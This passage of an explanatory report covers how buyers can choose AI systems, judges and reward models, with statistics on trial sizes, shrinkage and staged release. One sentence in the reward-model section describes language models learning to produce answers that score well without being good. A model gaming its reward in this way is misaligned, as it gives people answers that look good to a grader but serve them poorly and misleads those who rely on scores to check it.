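Usami and colleagues also showed judges two identical answers, for which the only right verdict is a tie. In their main test, two judges called a tie on all 102 pairs, with both a neutral prompt and a stricter one. A judge that always answered "tie" would also pass this test, so the researchers measured how often each judge chose the correct answer over a wrong one of similar length. Qwen2.5-32B did so 82% of the time with the neutral prompt but only 59% with the strict one. Changing the prompt can change a judge as much as replacing the model, so a buyer should test the exact combination of model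 and prompt it plans to use.

An acceptable average can also hide a serious weakness. In a further test on 485 questions, one judge passed both of the researchers' overall thresholds. But with the strict prompt, it chose the correct answer in only 58 of 154 cases on questions about following precise instructions, counting ties as failures.

### Agreement with people

A judge that ranks answers well can still be too harsh or too lenient, which matters when a company sets a pass mark for its scores. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that scores answers 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation between its scores and people's scores could be 0.95, while its Cohen's kappa, a measure of exact agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.45.

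One study tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers that three trained annotators had compared with reference answers. Thirty-six models correlated with the annotators' average at 0.80 or above, but only 27 also agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.80).

The most advanced models weren't the best judges. Meta's Llama 3 70B, from 2024, had the highest correlation, 0.88, while the much newer GPT-5 chat model had 0.81. The task was fairly simple because the judges could see the correct answer, and the correlations combine different questions, which creates the problem described above. Even so, a high rank on a general leaderboard doesn't replace testing how well a model judges.

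Agreement can be lower in specialised work. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for AI agents that predict faults in industrial equipment. Two experts rated 30 of its test scenarios for realism, difficulty and the correctness of the official solution. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.74 for difficulty, 0.78 for realism and 0.82 for correctness. Patel and colleagues report that an AI judge reached only 0.61 on the same sample.

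With 30 scenarios, the experts' own figures have a margin of error of about 0.07, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Also, the raters judged test questions rather than agents' answers. The result is a good reason not to let this judge replace an expert in approving new scenarios, but it is only indirect evidence of how well the judge would grade an agent.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

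These comparisons assume that people's ratings are a sound standard. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an item has more than one reasonable rating. For example, whether a comment is toxic may depend on context the rater doesn't have. Most tests still require raters to pick one option and treat the majority's choice as correct.

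A buyer can choose the wrong judge if people and AI systems settle doubtful cases differently. Suppose a company has 100 comments, of which 60 are clear and 40 could reasonably be labelled either "toxic" or "not toxic". When forced to choose, people label all 40 "not toxic".

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear comments rated correctly | 50 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Verdict on the 40 doubtful comments | Not toxic | Toxic |
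| Agreement with people's forced choices | 90% | 60% |
| Correct decisions, if the company wants to block anything people could reasonably call toxic | 50% | 100% |

The usual test favours Judge A, although Judge B is perfect for this company's purpose.

Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to mark every option they consider reasonable. These options form the rater's response set. They calculate the share of raters who marked each option, do the same for repeated answers from each judge, and choose the judge whose shares have the smallest average squared difference from the raters' shares. They also prove that, in general, nobody can reconstruct response sets from forced choices, even if raters make no mistakes. If 30% of people choose "toxic", perhaps only those 30% find the label reasonable, or perhaps 90% do but most of them prefer the other label when they have to pick one.

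The final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets, though the typical difference may be much smaller.

The earlier version includes a case in which the response-set method did worse than the standard one. The public comment data for that case had only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who hadn't chosen "toxic" would also have accepted that label. When they assumed none would have, the standard method picked the best of five judges, which matched people's blocking decisions on 61% of comments, while the response-set method picked one that matched on only 6%. When they assumed 40% would have, the standard method's pick matched on 42% and the response-set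 method's on 96%. Response sets are therefore worth collecting, but the buyer should also compare judges on the decision the judges will be used to make.

A simpler improvement is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

### How well accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness

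Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of cases in which the better answer gets the higher score. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested what accuracy predicts. They trained ten reward models, each on data with a different share of wrong labels. They treated each in turn as the true standard and measured how well the other nine served as substitutes. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with the results of training, and reward models with similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different results. Testing with more answers per question improved the predictions.

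Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 partly to predict these results better. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and three other subjects. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would get 25%. One part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these questions, a good reward model's scores should differ more between right and wrong answers than between two right answers, such as "red" and "green".

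In a test of whether the benchmark predicts best-of-n results, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers from one language model, on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and average result was 0.87. With that correlation, the reward model with the higher benchmark score selects better answers in about 84% of pairs, though less often within a shortlist of strong models.

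An average score can also hide a model's weakness in the subject a buyer cares about. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small reward model, led the published table with an average of 84.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model acting as a judge, averaged 79.5. On mathematics, however, Gemini scored 89.8 and Skywork scored 77.6.

The benchmark predicted training results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 did about equally well. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they were built on a different model from the one being trained. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but "not sufficient", and advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own base model instead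 of using that reward model directly.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains another way accuracy can mislead. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the distances between them. At each step, the usual training methods make an answer more likely if it scored above the average for the model's answers, and less likely if it scored below. The change is bigger the further the score is from the average, so the model hardly changes if all its answers score nearly the same.

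Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of four answers, whose true quality is 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| True quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Reward model B | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Reward model A ranks all six pairs correctly, while B gets one wrong. For a small first step of training, the gain in true quality is proportional to the covariance between reward and quality, which is 0.0125 for A and 0.4 for B. B therefore improves the language model 32 times as fast in that step, despite being less accurate.

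Multiplying A's scores by 32 would remove the difference, so the comparison is fair only if both reward models use the same scale overall. For example, A might give very low scores to gibberish and very high ones to expert prose, leaving little of its range for the answers this model writes.

How fast a reward model can train a language model depends on reward variance, the variance of the scores it gives to the answers that language model is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The limit is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so it doubles when the variance falls to an eighth. It holds for gains in true quality as well as in the reward model's own scores, however accurate the reward model is. A second theorem shows, for a simplified kind of language model, that training with a perfectly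 accurate reward model can be slower than training with a very inaccurate one by any factor.

They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with another reward model standing in for true human preferences. They made one perfectly accurate reward model by squeezing the true scores closer together, which gave it a reward variance of 0.111. The language model improved faster with a second reward model, which ordered only 66% of pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.630. Across all the reward models, true improvement after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. A measure that combined variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

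These correlations come from only a few reward models, including the artificial one, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Inaccurate reward models also become more dangerous as training goes on, because the language model learns to produce answers that score well without being good. In another experiment, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's scores the most but didn't improve the answers' true quality the most.

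For best-of-n, the variance of a reward model's scores doesn't matter as long as no scores tie, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. A developer may therefore be right to choose one reward model for filtering answers and a different one for training.

Variance also depends on the language model, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models.

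### Choosing and checking an evaluator

The buyer should start from the use and test for that.

| Use | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Whether average scores put several systems in the same order as people do, and whether the judge favours any system's style |
| Picking the best answer | Recovery and the correlation within questions |
| Supplying the reward | Accuracy and reward variance on answers from the model to be trained, then results from a short training run |
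| Applying a pass mark | Exact agreement with people near the mark |

A test for best-of-n should use the buyer's own questions, several answers to each from the model the buyer will use, and reference ratings from evaluators who have passed their own test. It shouldn't include obviously bad answers unless the model often produces them. A test with 500 questions would measure recovery to within about seven percentage points, judging by the margin of error in Landesberg's study. In that study, recovery reached about half the possible gain when the correlation within questions was around 0.4. If the correlation is lower, a buyer may do better to spend the money on something other than extra answers.

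The same test can measure ties and biases with little extra work. The buyer can count how often the top two answers tie, show every pair in both orders, include some identical pairs, and pad a few answers with sentences that add nothing to see whether their scores rise. If the verdict changes with the order, the buyer should treat the pair as a tie. Results for each type of question are worth reading separately, since an average could hide a failure on the type that matters most.

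Finally, some part of the evaluation should work without any AI judge. Patel and colleagues warn that if AI judges do all the scoring on a leaderboard, people have no way to notice when a new judge model or prompt has shifted the scores. They describe a benchmark, Gaia2, in which a program compares the steps an agent took with steps that people had marked as correct. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of the runs the program passed were correct, and it passed 95% of the correct runs.

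Many buyers could use simpler checks. A program can check whether code runs, a total matches the invoice or an answer stays under a word limit, and a person can grade a small random sample each month. If an AI judge's scores rise but these results don't improve, the buyer should examine the judge before concluding that the system has improved.

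## Testing candidates on samples of the real work

A work-sample trial tests candidates on a sample of the tasks they would do on the job. Its score measures the criterion directly, so the main source of error is which tasks happen to be sampled. If the imagined hospital draws tasks at random from its own work and grades them correctly, a trial of 20 tasks has a predictive validity of about 0.5 for the candidates in the earlier example, the same as the exam, and a trial of 100 tasks has a validity of about 0.8. Choosing the top scorer of ten on the longer trial would give the hospital a system that succeeds about 77% of the time, compared with 75% using the exam and 79% with perfect knowledge.

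Real trials do worse than this, because the tasks are never a perfect sample and graders make mistakes. Most of the evidence on how much worse comes from research on hiring people.

### Work samples in hiring

In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised how well various hiring methods predict job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) revised most of Schmidt and Hunter's figures downwards in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*.

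| Method | 1998 estimate of r | Revised r | 10th percentile across settings | Chance that the higher scorer of two is better, at the revised r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
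| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

Many of the old figures were too high because researchers had over-corrected for range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job. Employers had seldom used the test in question to hire them, so their scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' scores. Earlier summaries still applied large corrections taken from studies of applicants. Hunter, Schmidt and Le had earlier claimed the opposite, that research had understated the validity of ability tests. Other researchers have objected that range restriction can matter among current employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only if the employer was very selective and used something close to the test, which they think was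 rare. A newer analysis of 113 studies from this century puts the validity of ability tests even lower, at 0.23.

The estimate for work samples fell instead because better data became available. Sackett and colleagues took the new figure from an analysis of 54 studies covering 10,469 people. The average observed correlation with job performance was 0.26, or 0.33 after allowing for noise in the performance measures.

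Work samples are no longer the best single method for hiring people. The case for them now is that they are fairly dependable and, like all the methods at the top of the revised list, specific to the job. Structured interviews have a higher average validity, but their validity varies so much between settings that a cautious employer might prefer a work sample.

A trial on real tasks can probably predict more about an AI system than about a person. An applicant has time for only a few tasks, and may try harder under observation than they would in an ordinary week. Work samples also suit only people who already know the job. An AI system can attempt hundreds of tasks in a day, and the buyer can give every candidate the same tasks and then use the exact version that passed.

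### New York's teachers

In *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?*, Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008) compared teachers' certification with how much their pupils improved. They used six years of data on New York pupils in grades four to eight and adjusted for the pupils' earlier test scores and background.

Certified and uncertified teachers had practically the same effect on mathematics scores. Teachers recruited abroad did slightly worse, and those from Teach for America, a selective programme for graduates, did slightly better, each by about 0.02 standard deviations of pupils' scores. But among elementary school teachers, the best quarter raised mathematics scores by 0.33 standard deviations more than the worst quarter, a difference more than ten times as large as either of those gaps.

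New York's Teaching Fellows programme accepted fewer than 15% of applicants, based on essays, interviews and a five-minute sample lesson. Its teachers had attended more selective colleges than certified teachers had, but they were no more effective on average. The selection may still have kept out some poor teachers, since nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

Early classroom results were much more informative. For new elementary teachers, average mathematics results varied between classes with a standard deviation of 0.21, and the part that stayed with the teacher from class to class had a standard deviation of 0.12. The results of one class and the same teacher's next class therefore have a correlation of about 0.33 (0.12² ÷ 0.21²). The average of two classes has a correlation of about 0.70 with the teacher's lasting effectiveness. Kane and colleagues shrink these averages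 to allow for luck, so if a new teacher's first two classes finish 0.20 above expectation, the best estimate of that teacher's effect is about 0.10.

The pupils weren't randomly assigned to teachers, and test scores are only part of what a school wants. Kane and colleagues also warn that if jobs came to depend on these results, some teachers might cheat or teach only what the tests cover. But the study gives schools good reason to hire teachers provisionally and see some of their work before deciding whether to keep them.

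### Running a trial of AI systems

One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview* argues that a company should interview an AI system as rigorously as it would a person who was going to advise many others. The hospital's best source of tasks is its own records. It could divide last quarter's requests into types, such as discharge letters and guideline searches, and draw some at random from each. Where real data is scarce or sensitive, *Stop chasing AI benchmarks* (Candelon, Evgeniou and colleagues, 2025) suggests using made-up cases. Experts can also write tasks based on past work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience did this for GDPval, one of the benchmarks of paid work described earlier, using real legal briefs, care plans and presentations.

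Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) recommends tasks of medium difficulty, because a task that every system completes, or none does, doesn't show which is better. That is good advice for ranking systems, but a trial without easy tasks will understate how often a system succeeds, and the hospital needs that success rate to decide whether to adopt any of them.

The hospital should keep the tasks and answers private. It should also check that vendors won't store what it sends them or use it for training.

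Every candidate should get the same instructions, documents and tools, and the same limits on time and money. These limits can change the result. Candelon and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1, which led many benchmarks at its release, did poorly in a competition that capped computing power. The hospital should set the limits it would accept in daily use, and spend equal effort adapting its instructions to each system. Otherwise it may choose the system its staff already know how to prompt.

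Before anyone sees an answer, the hospital should write down what counts as success, how to score refusals and half-finished work, and which errors are serious enough to rule a system out. If graders make up the rules as they go, they can easily fit them to the system they like.

Graders shouldn't know which system produced an answer. To hide this, someone can remove names and telltale formatting from the answers and shuffle their order. Who does the grading matters as much here as in any other evaluation.

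Finally, the people who will use the system should take part by phrasing requests in their own words, and the hospital should measure how long they spend correcting the results. Human reviewers can also find problems that a better model wouldn't solve. Candelon and colleagues describe a company that tested a chatbot for personnel questions and traced a significant share of its errors to faulty updates in the company's own data.

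### How many tasks a trial needs

Suppose one system succeeds at 75% of tasks and another at 70%. The usual standard for a trial is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the gap is real. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that, with one attempt per task, amounts to

number of tasks = 7.85 × variance of the difference on one task ÷ gap²

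where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from a 5% risk of a false positive and 80% power.

If each system gets different tasks, the variance is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30, or 0.3975. The trial then needs 7.85 × 0.3975 ÷ 0.05², or about 1,250 tasks per system.

If both systems get the same tasks, only the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes the standard method for this case, McNemar's test, which uses the number of these disagreements. If the systems disagree on 15% of tasks, the variance is 0.15 − 0.05², or 0.1475, and the formula gives about 460 tasks. A slightly more exact version gives 470. With 470 tasks, the better system would win about 47 of the disagreements and lose about 23.

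If the candidates disagreed on 30% of tasks, the number of tasks required would double to about 940, so a small pilot to estimate the disagreement rate is worthwhile. Smaller gaps require many more tasks because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Detecting a two-point gap with 15% disagreement takes about 2,900 shared tasks. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, notes that a two-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

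Related tasks give less information than independent ones. Miller's example is MGSM, a test of 250 math problems, each posed in ten languages. Treating its 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, when the correct figure was 1.62. The test was only as precise as one with about 700 independent questions. Ten questions about one patient's record could cause the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If the true error is twice the reported one, a trial needs four times as many tasks to achieve the reported precision.

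Running each task more than once also helps, but less than adding tasks. In one of Miller's examples, where a system's chance of success varies evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%, running each task twice cuts the variance of the system's score by a third, while doubling the number of tasks cuts it by half.

### Choosing needs less than proving

A buyer who has to pick one of two systems doesn't need proof that the chosen one is better. Manski and Tetenov (2016) make this argument about medical trials in *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice*. They consider statistical power only loosely connected to good treatment choices, and propose making a trial large enough that the resulting choice is close to the best one.

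The table shows what happens if the hospital picks the candidate with the higher score and tosses a coin after a tie. As before, the assumptions are a true gap of five points and disagreement on 15% of tasks.

| Shared tasks | Chance of choosing the better system | Average loss from wrong choices (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 97% | 0.2 |
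| 470 | over 99% | under 0.1 |

With 100 shared tasks, the hospital chooses correctly nine times in ten. A different gap wouldn't change the average loss much, because a wrong choice loses fewer points when the gap is smaller and is less likely when the gap is larger. If the rate of disagreement stays the same, the average loss from a 100-task trial is at most about 0.7 points, whatever the gap.

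Microsoft suggests that five to ten scenarios are enough to start. Ten would nearly always distinguish a system that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time, but they would identify the better of two systems five percentage points apart only slightly more often than chance. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a writer tried AI agents on three tasks from the organisation's own work. Three tasks can't rank similar systems, so the exercise is best read as a way to learn what is difficult for agents.

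Choosing the leading candidate makes sense when the candidates cost the same and the hospital has no system yet. If staff already use one, a new system's expected advantage should be large enough to justify retraining them and rebuilding whatever depends on the old system.

### Elimination in rounds

Testing many candidates equally wastes effort on systems that are clearly poor. Successive halving, also called sequential halving, tests every candidate briefly, drops the worse half, tests the rest for longer and repeats until one remains. *Trajectory-Aware Best-Arm Identification for Local Search Allocation in Bayesian Optimization and Beyond* (2026) describes a version in which each round gets an equal share of the budget, split among the surviving candidates.

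Suppose the hospital has 16 candidates and can afford 1,920 graded answers, or 480 per round.

| Round | Systems | New tasks for each system | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 30 | 480 |
| 2 | 8 | 60 | 480 |
| 3 | 4 | 120 | 480 |
| 4 | 2 | 240 | 480 |

By the end, the two finalists have both done the same 450 tasks, nearly enough to detect a five-point gap with 80% power. Equal testing would have given every system 120 tasks. Bad luck could eliminate the best candidate in the first round, but it only has to finish in the top half on 30 tasks. To estimate the winner's success rate in use, the hospital should rely mainly on the last round, since luck may have helped the winner survive the earlier ones.

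Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen used a version of this method to search for good models that hardly anyone downloads (*Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, 2026). They tested more than 2,000 variants of four small open models on up to 2,500 questions each. In every family, some obscure variants beat the popular ones. Among variants of Llama 3.1 8B, the search raised the best score on a set of school mathematics problems from 83.2% to 96.0%. More than 90% of these overlooked models had no documentation of the relevant strength, so a buyer could hardly have found them without testing.

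The benchmark questions are public, so some variants may have been trained on them. Choosing the highest score among hundreds of models also favours models that scored well by chance, and the smallest gains, about one point, could be mostly chance. A gain of 13 points is too large to be explained by chance alone.

Kahana and colleagues then measured how well each search method found the best model with an average budget of 50 questions per model. The figures are for the Llama family, averaged over 100 repetitions.

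| Method | Average rank of the chosen model | Its average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best official model, no search | 41 | 71.3% |
| Equal testing | 115 | 70.5% |
| Standard successive halving | 30 | 72.0% |
| Modified successive halving | 3 | 73.6% |

Equal testing chose a worse model, on average, than taking the best official one. With hundreds of candidates and 50 questions each, a mediocre model often got the top score by luck. The modified method gave all surviving models the same questions. It cut the field to 100 after the first round because most of the uploaded models were poor or broken. A buyer choosing among ten reputable systems has less to gain from a harsh first cut. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) tested successive halving on a related problem, choosing among small add-ons to a language model. Successive halving did about as well as equal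 testing with substantially fewer evaluations.

If grading costs more than running the systems, the hospital can also save money by running every candidate on many tasks and sending graders mainly those on which the answers differ. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) tests Select-LLM, a method that starts with the questions on which the models agree least and then looks for those that best separate the leaders. Across 23 datasets, it needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer graded questions than the strongest alternative to identify the best model. Tasks selected this way are harder than average, so the hospital shouldn't use them to estimate a system's overall success rate.

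### Staged release and live comparison

Some effects appear only when people depend on a system. Staff may stop checking its summaries, or spend so long correcting them that they save no time. A hospital can look for these effects by releasing the system in stages. At first the system handles live requests, but staff work as before without using its answers. Then one ward uses it. If that goes well, the hospital randomly assigns requests or wards to the two leading systems, or to one system and the old way of working. The hospital should decide beforehand which results would make it stop.

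Live comparison usually needs more tasks than a trial, because each request goes to only one system. Detecting the earlier five-point gap would take about 1,250 requests per system, which a hospital splitting 100 requests a day between two systems would collect in 25 days. Grading them all may be too expensive. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) presents a method that chooses only the most informative requests from a live stream for grading and updates its choice of model as the grades come in. It also accounts for the loss from using worse models along the way.

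Randomly assigning single requests doesn't work well if the system changes how staff handle other requests, because a doctor who learns something from it will apply that to the next patient too. Randomising whole wards or practices is better in such cases. *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* reports a trial that randomised British general practices to test a website that advises on treatment. The plan was to review 60 patient records from ten practices with the tool and 60 from ten without it, enough to detect a difference of about 25 percentage points with 79% power.

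The records eventually came from only seven practices per group, which somewhat reduced the statistical power. Also, only 25% of the sampled records from practices without the tool contained poor treatment choices, so a 25-point improvement would have required the tool to eliminate all of them. A trial has little chance of showing a benefit if the existing work is good, so a buyer should first measure how good it is.

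The researchers assumed that patients of the same practice resemble one another only slightly on this outcome (a correlation of 0.01). If the correlation were 0.05, a sample with 50 records from each ward would provide less than a third as much information as the same number of independent records. Adding wards would then help far more than adding records from the same wards.

### How a trial can mislead

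A sample with the wrong mixture of tasks can reverse the ranking. Suppose system A succeeds at 90% of discharge letters and 50% of referrals, while system B succeeds at 80% and 70%. If four-fifths of the trial tasks are letters, A leads by 82% to 78%. But if letters make up half of the real work, B is better by 75% to 70%. The hospital should report results for each type of task and weight them by how common that type is. If different systems lead on different types, it should estimate these weights as carefully as it grades the work.

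Grading errors make the difference between systems look smaller. If a grader misjudges one in ten answers, good and bad alike, success rates of 75% and 70% will appear as 70% and 66%, and the trial will need about 2,100 tasks per system instead of 1,250 to detect the difference. Graders can also be consistently too lenient, like the automated tests in METR's study. Having specialists regrade a few dozen randomly chosen answers will usually reveal either problem.

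Checking an AI judge this way requires human grades, which are expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects a small set of answers for people to grade. It looks for a set on which the judge agrees with other AI models about as much as it does on all the answers. This method needed 32.5% fewer human grades than random selection to estimate the judge's reliability equally well.

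Reusing the private tasks gradually makes their scores less reliable, even if no vendor sees the tasks. Suppose the hospital tries ten equally good versions of its instructions on the same 100 tasks, and any two versions disagree on 15% of them. The version with the highest score will appear about four points better than it is. The inflation can be greater if staff keep adjusting the instructions after reading the failures. An improvement that disappears on new tasks is a sign of this problem. It is safest to set aside some tasks for the final decision, use them once and then replace them.

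An average can also miss rare but severe errors. A system that makes a dangerous mistake once in 200 tasks has about a 60% chance of making none in a trial of 100. Even after 100 tasks without such an error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 random tasks with no such error. Most buyers can't run that many, so they should count severe errors separately, test situations in which those errors are most likely, and have a person approve any action that could do serious harm. Candelon and colleagues also recommend testing whether users can manipulate a system into ignoring its safeguards.

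Updates can make a trial's results obsolete. The hospital should record the exact version and settings, save the answers, and repeat the trial when the model, its tools or the instructions change. Some answers will differ even if nothing has changed, because most systems don't answer identically twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* accounts for this by comparing two samples from the same model before comparing different models. If two runs of the old version differ on 12% of tasks, then a 15% difference between the old and new versions is mostly ordinary variation.

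With the same method, the buyer decides in advance how large a change would matter, which helps prevent the common mistake of treating "no significant difference" as "no change". If a 100-task trial finds no significant difference after an update, the success rate could still have fallen by five points, since the margin of error is nearly eight points when the two versions' results differ on 15% of tasks. A buyer needs to run about 510 tasks on both versions to show that the success rate has changed by less than five points in either direction. With only 100 tasks, a buyer can still detect a large drop, and can watch for a smaller one by having staff grade a few live answers each week.

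## Combining cheap scores with costly trials

A trial on real work usually predicts performance better than a benchmark does, but someone has to grade every answer, whereas public benchmark scores are free. Most buyers should use the benchmark to decide which systems to try, then use the trial to choose among them.

### Twenty candidates, five trials

Suppose the hospital has twenty candidate AI systems. Their benchmark scores have a validity of 0.5, a trial of 100 tasks has a validity of 0.8, and the errors in the two measures are independent. Trying all twenty systems would mean grading 2,000 answers. The hospital would rather grade 500, which is enough to try five.

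On average, the top score is 1.867 standard deviations above the mean among twenty candidates and 1.163 among five. The gain formula then gives, in standard deviations of ability:

- benchmark alone: 0.5 × 1.867 = 0.93
- trial of five random candidates: 0.8 × 1.163 = 0.93
- trial of all twenty: 0.8 × 1.867 = 1.49

The hospital first selects the five systems with the highest benchmark scores out of twenty. Their scores average 1.21 standard deviations above the mean, so their ability averages 0.5 × 1.21 = 0.61 above it. The hospital then tries all five and picks the one that does best. The five are slightly more alike than the full twenty, so the standard deviation of their ability is about 0.90 and the trial's validity among them is about 0.77. The trial therefore adds 1.163 × 0.77 × 0.90 = 0.81, for a total of about 1.41.

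Choosing by the benchmark alone is no better than trying five random systems, but using the benchmark to pick which five to try raises the gain by half. The hospital ends up with a system that succeeds at about 78.5% of its tasks. Grading four times as many answers would have raised that to 79%.

| Systems tried, in benchmark order | Expected gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1 (no trial needed) | 0.93 |
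| 2 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.48 |
| 20 | 1.49 |

The best of the twenty systems makes the shortlist of five only about six times in ten. The hospital loses little from this, because when the best system is missing, the shortlist usually contains another that is nearly as good.

Giving each of the twenty systems 25 tasks would also use 500 graded answers, but a trial that short has a validity of about 0.55 and would give a gain of only 1.02. Even a benchmark with a validity of 0.2 would be worth using to pick the five, since the gain would be about 1.15, compared with 0.93 for five picked at random.

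*The Multi-fidelity Multi-armed Bandit* (2016) derives a similar advantage for repeated choices, such as which advertisement to show. Its method uses cheap, biased tests to eliminate bad options and saves expensive tests for the few that still look promising. Spending on expensive tests then grows with the number of promising options rather than the total number.

### Adding one signal to another

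When signals have independent errors, the validity of their best weighted combination follows from a simple sum. For each signal, calculate r² ÷ (1 − r²), and call the total s. Then

joint validity = √(s ÷ (1 + s))

The trial contributes 0.64 ÷ 0.36 = 1.78 and the benchmark 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.33, for a total of 2.11. The joint validity is therefore √(2.11 ÷ 3.11), or 0.82. Once the hospital has trial results, adding the benchmark hardly improves on the trial's own 0.80. Combining two signals that each have a validity of 0.5 gives a much larger gain, from 0.5 to 0.63, but it would take five or six such signals to match the trial.

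Benchmarks rarely have independent errors, though. If two signals each have validity r and their correlation is c, their joint validity is r × √(2 ÷ (1 + c)). Two benchmarks with validities of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9 have a joint validity of only 0.51. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could use just five benchmarks to predict the rest of a model's published scores to within about four points, so a vendor's page of forty scores probably contains little more information than a well-chosen handful.

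In the best combination of benchmark and trial, a lead of one standard deviation on the benchmark counts as much as a lead of about two percentage points in the trial, so a buyer should use the benchmark only to choose between systems with nearly equal trial results. Benchmark scores can also save some grading. The method in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* starts by treating every model as equally likely to be the best, but a buyer who has earlier scores can start by giving higher odds to the models that scored better.

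### Shrinking the scores

Shrinkage corrects a measured score for noise:

shrunk score = expected score + w × (measured score − expected score)

As before, w is ability's share of the variance in scores. The expected score is what the buyer would have predicted without the test. This calculation made 78% on 500 tasks a better bet than 85% on 20 tasks.

The buyer needs to know how much the candidates really differ, and can estimate this from the scores themselves. A reader's comment under the online essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives a good practice example. Ten boxes contain gold coins. Each label gives the number of coins in the box plus an error, which is the difference between two dice rolls. One box is labelled 50, and its dice had only one side, so it contains exactly 50 coins. The labels on the other nine run from 36 to 60, and their errors came from 20-sided dice.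 Should you take the box labelled 60?

The nine noisy labels average 48.6, with a variance of about 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes. So w is 5 ÷ 71.5, or 0.07, and the label of 60 shrinks to 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4 = 49.4, which makes the box labelled 50 the better choice. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine boxes. The same subtraction works for trial scores, but the result is rough with only five or ten candidates.

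If the hospital has benchmark scores, it should shrink each system's trial result towards what the benchmark predicts for that system, instead of towards the average of all systems. Suppose two systems score 84% and 82% on the same 50 tasks. The first is one standard deviation below average on the benchmark and the second is one above, so with r = 0.5 the benchmark predicts success rates of 67% and 73%. The benchmark leaves three quarters of the variance in ability unexplained, or 27 of 36, and the noise in a 50-task trial has a variance of about 42. That makes w 27 ÷ 69, or 0.39:

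- first system: 67 + 0.39 × 17 = 73.6%
- second system: 73 + 0.39 × 9 = 76.5%

The second system is likely the better choice, despite its slightly lower trial score. If the trial had 500 tasks instead, w would be 0.87 and the first system would stay ahead, at 81.7% to 80.8%.

### Why the winner disappoints

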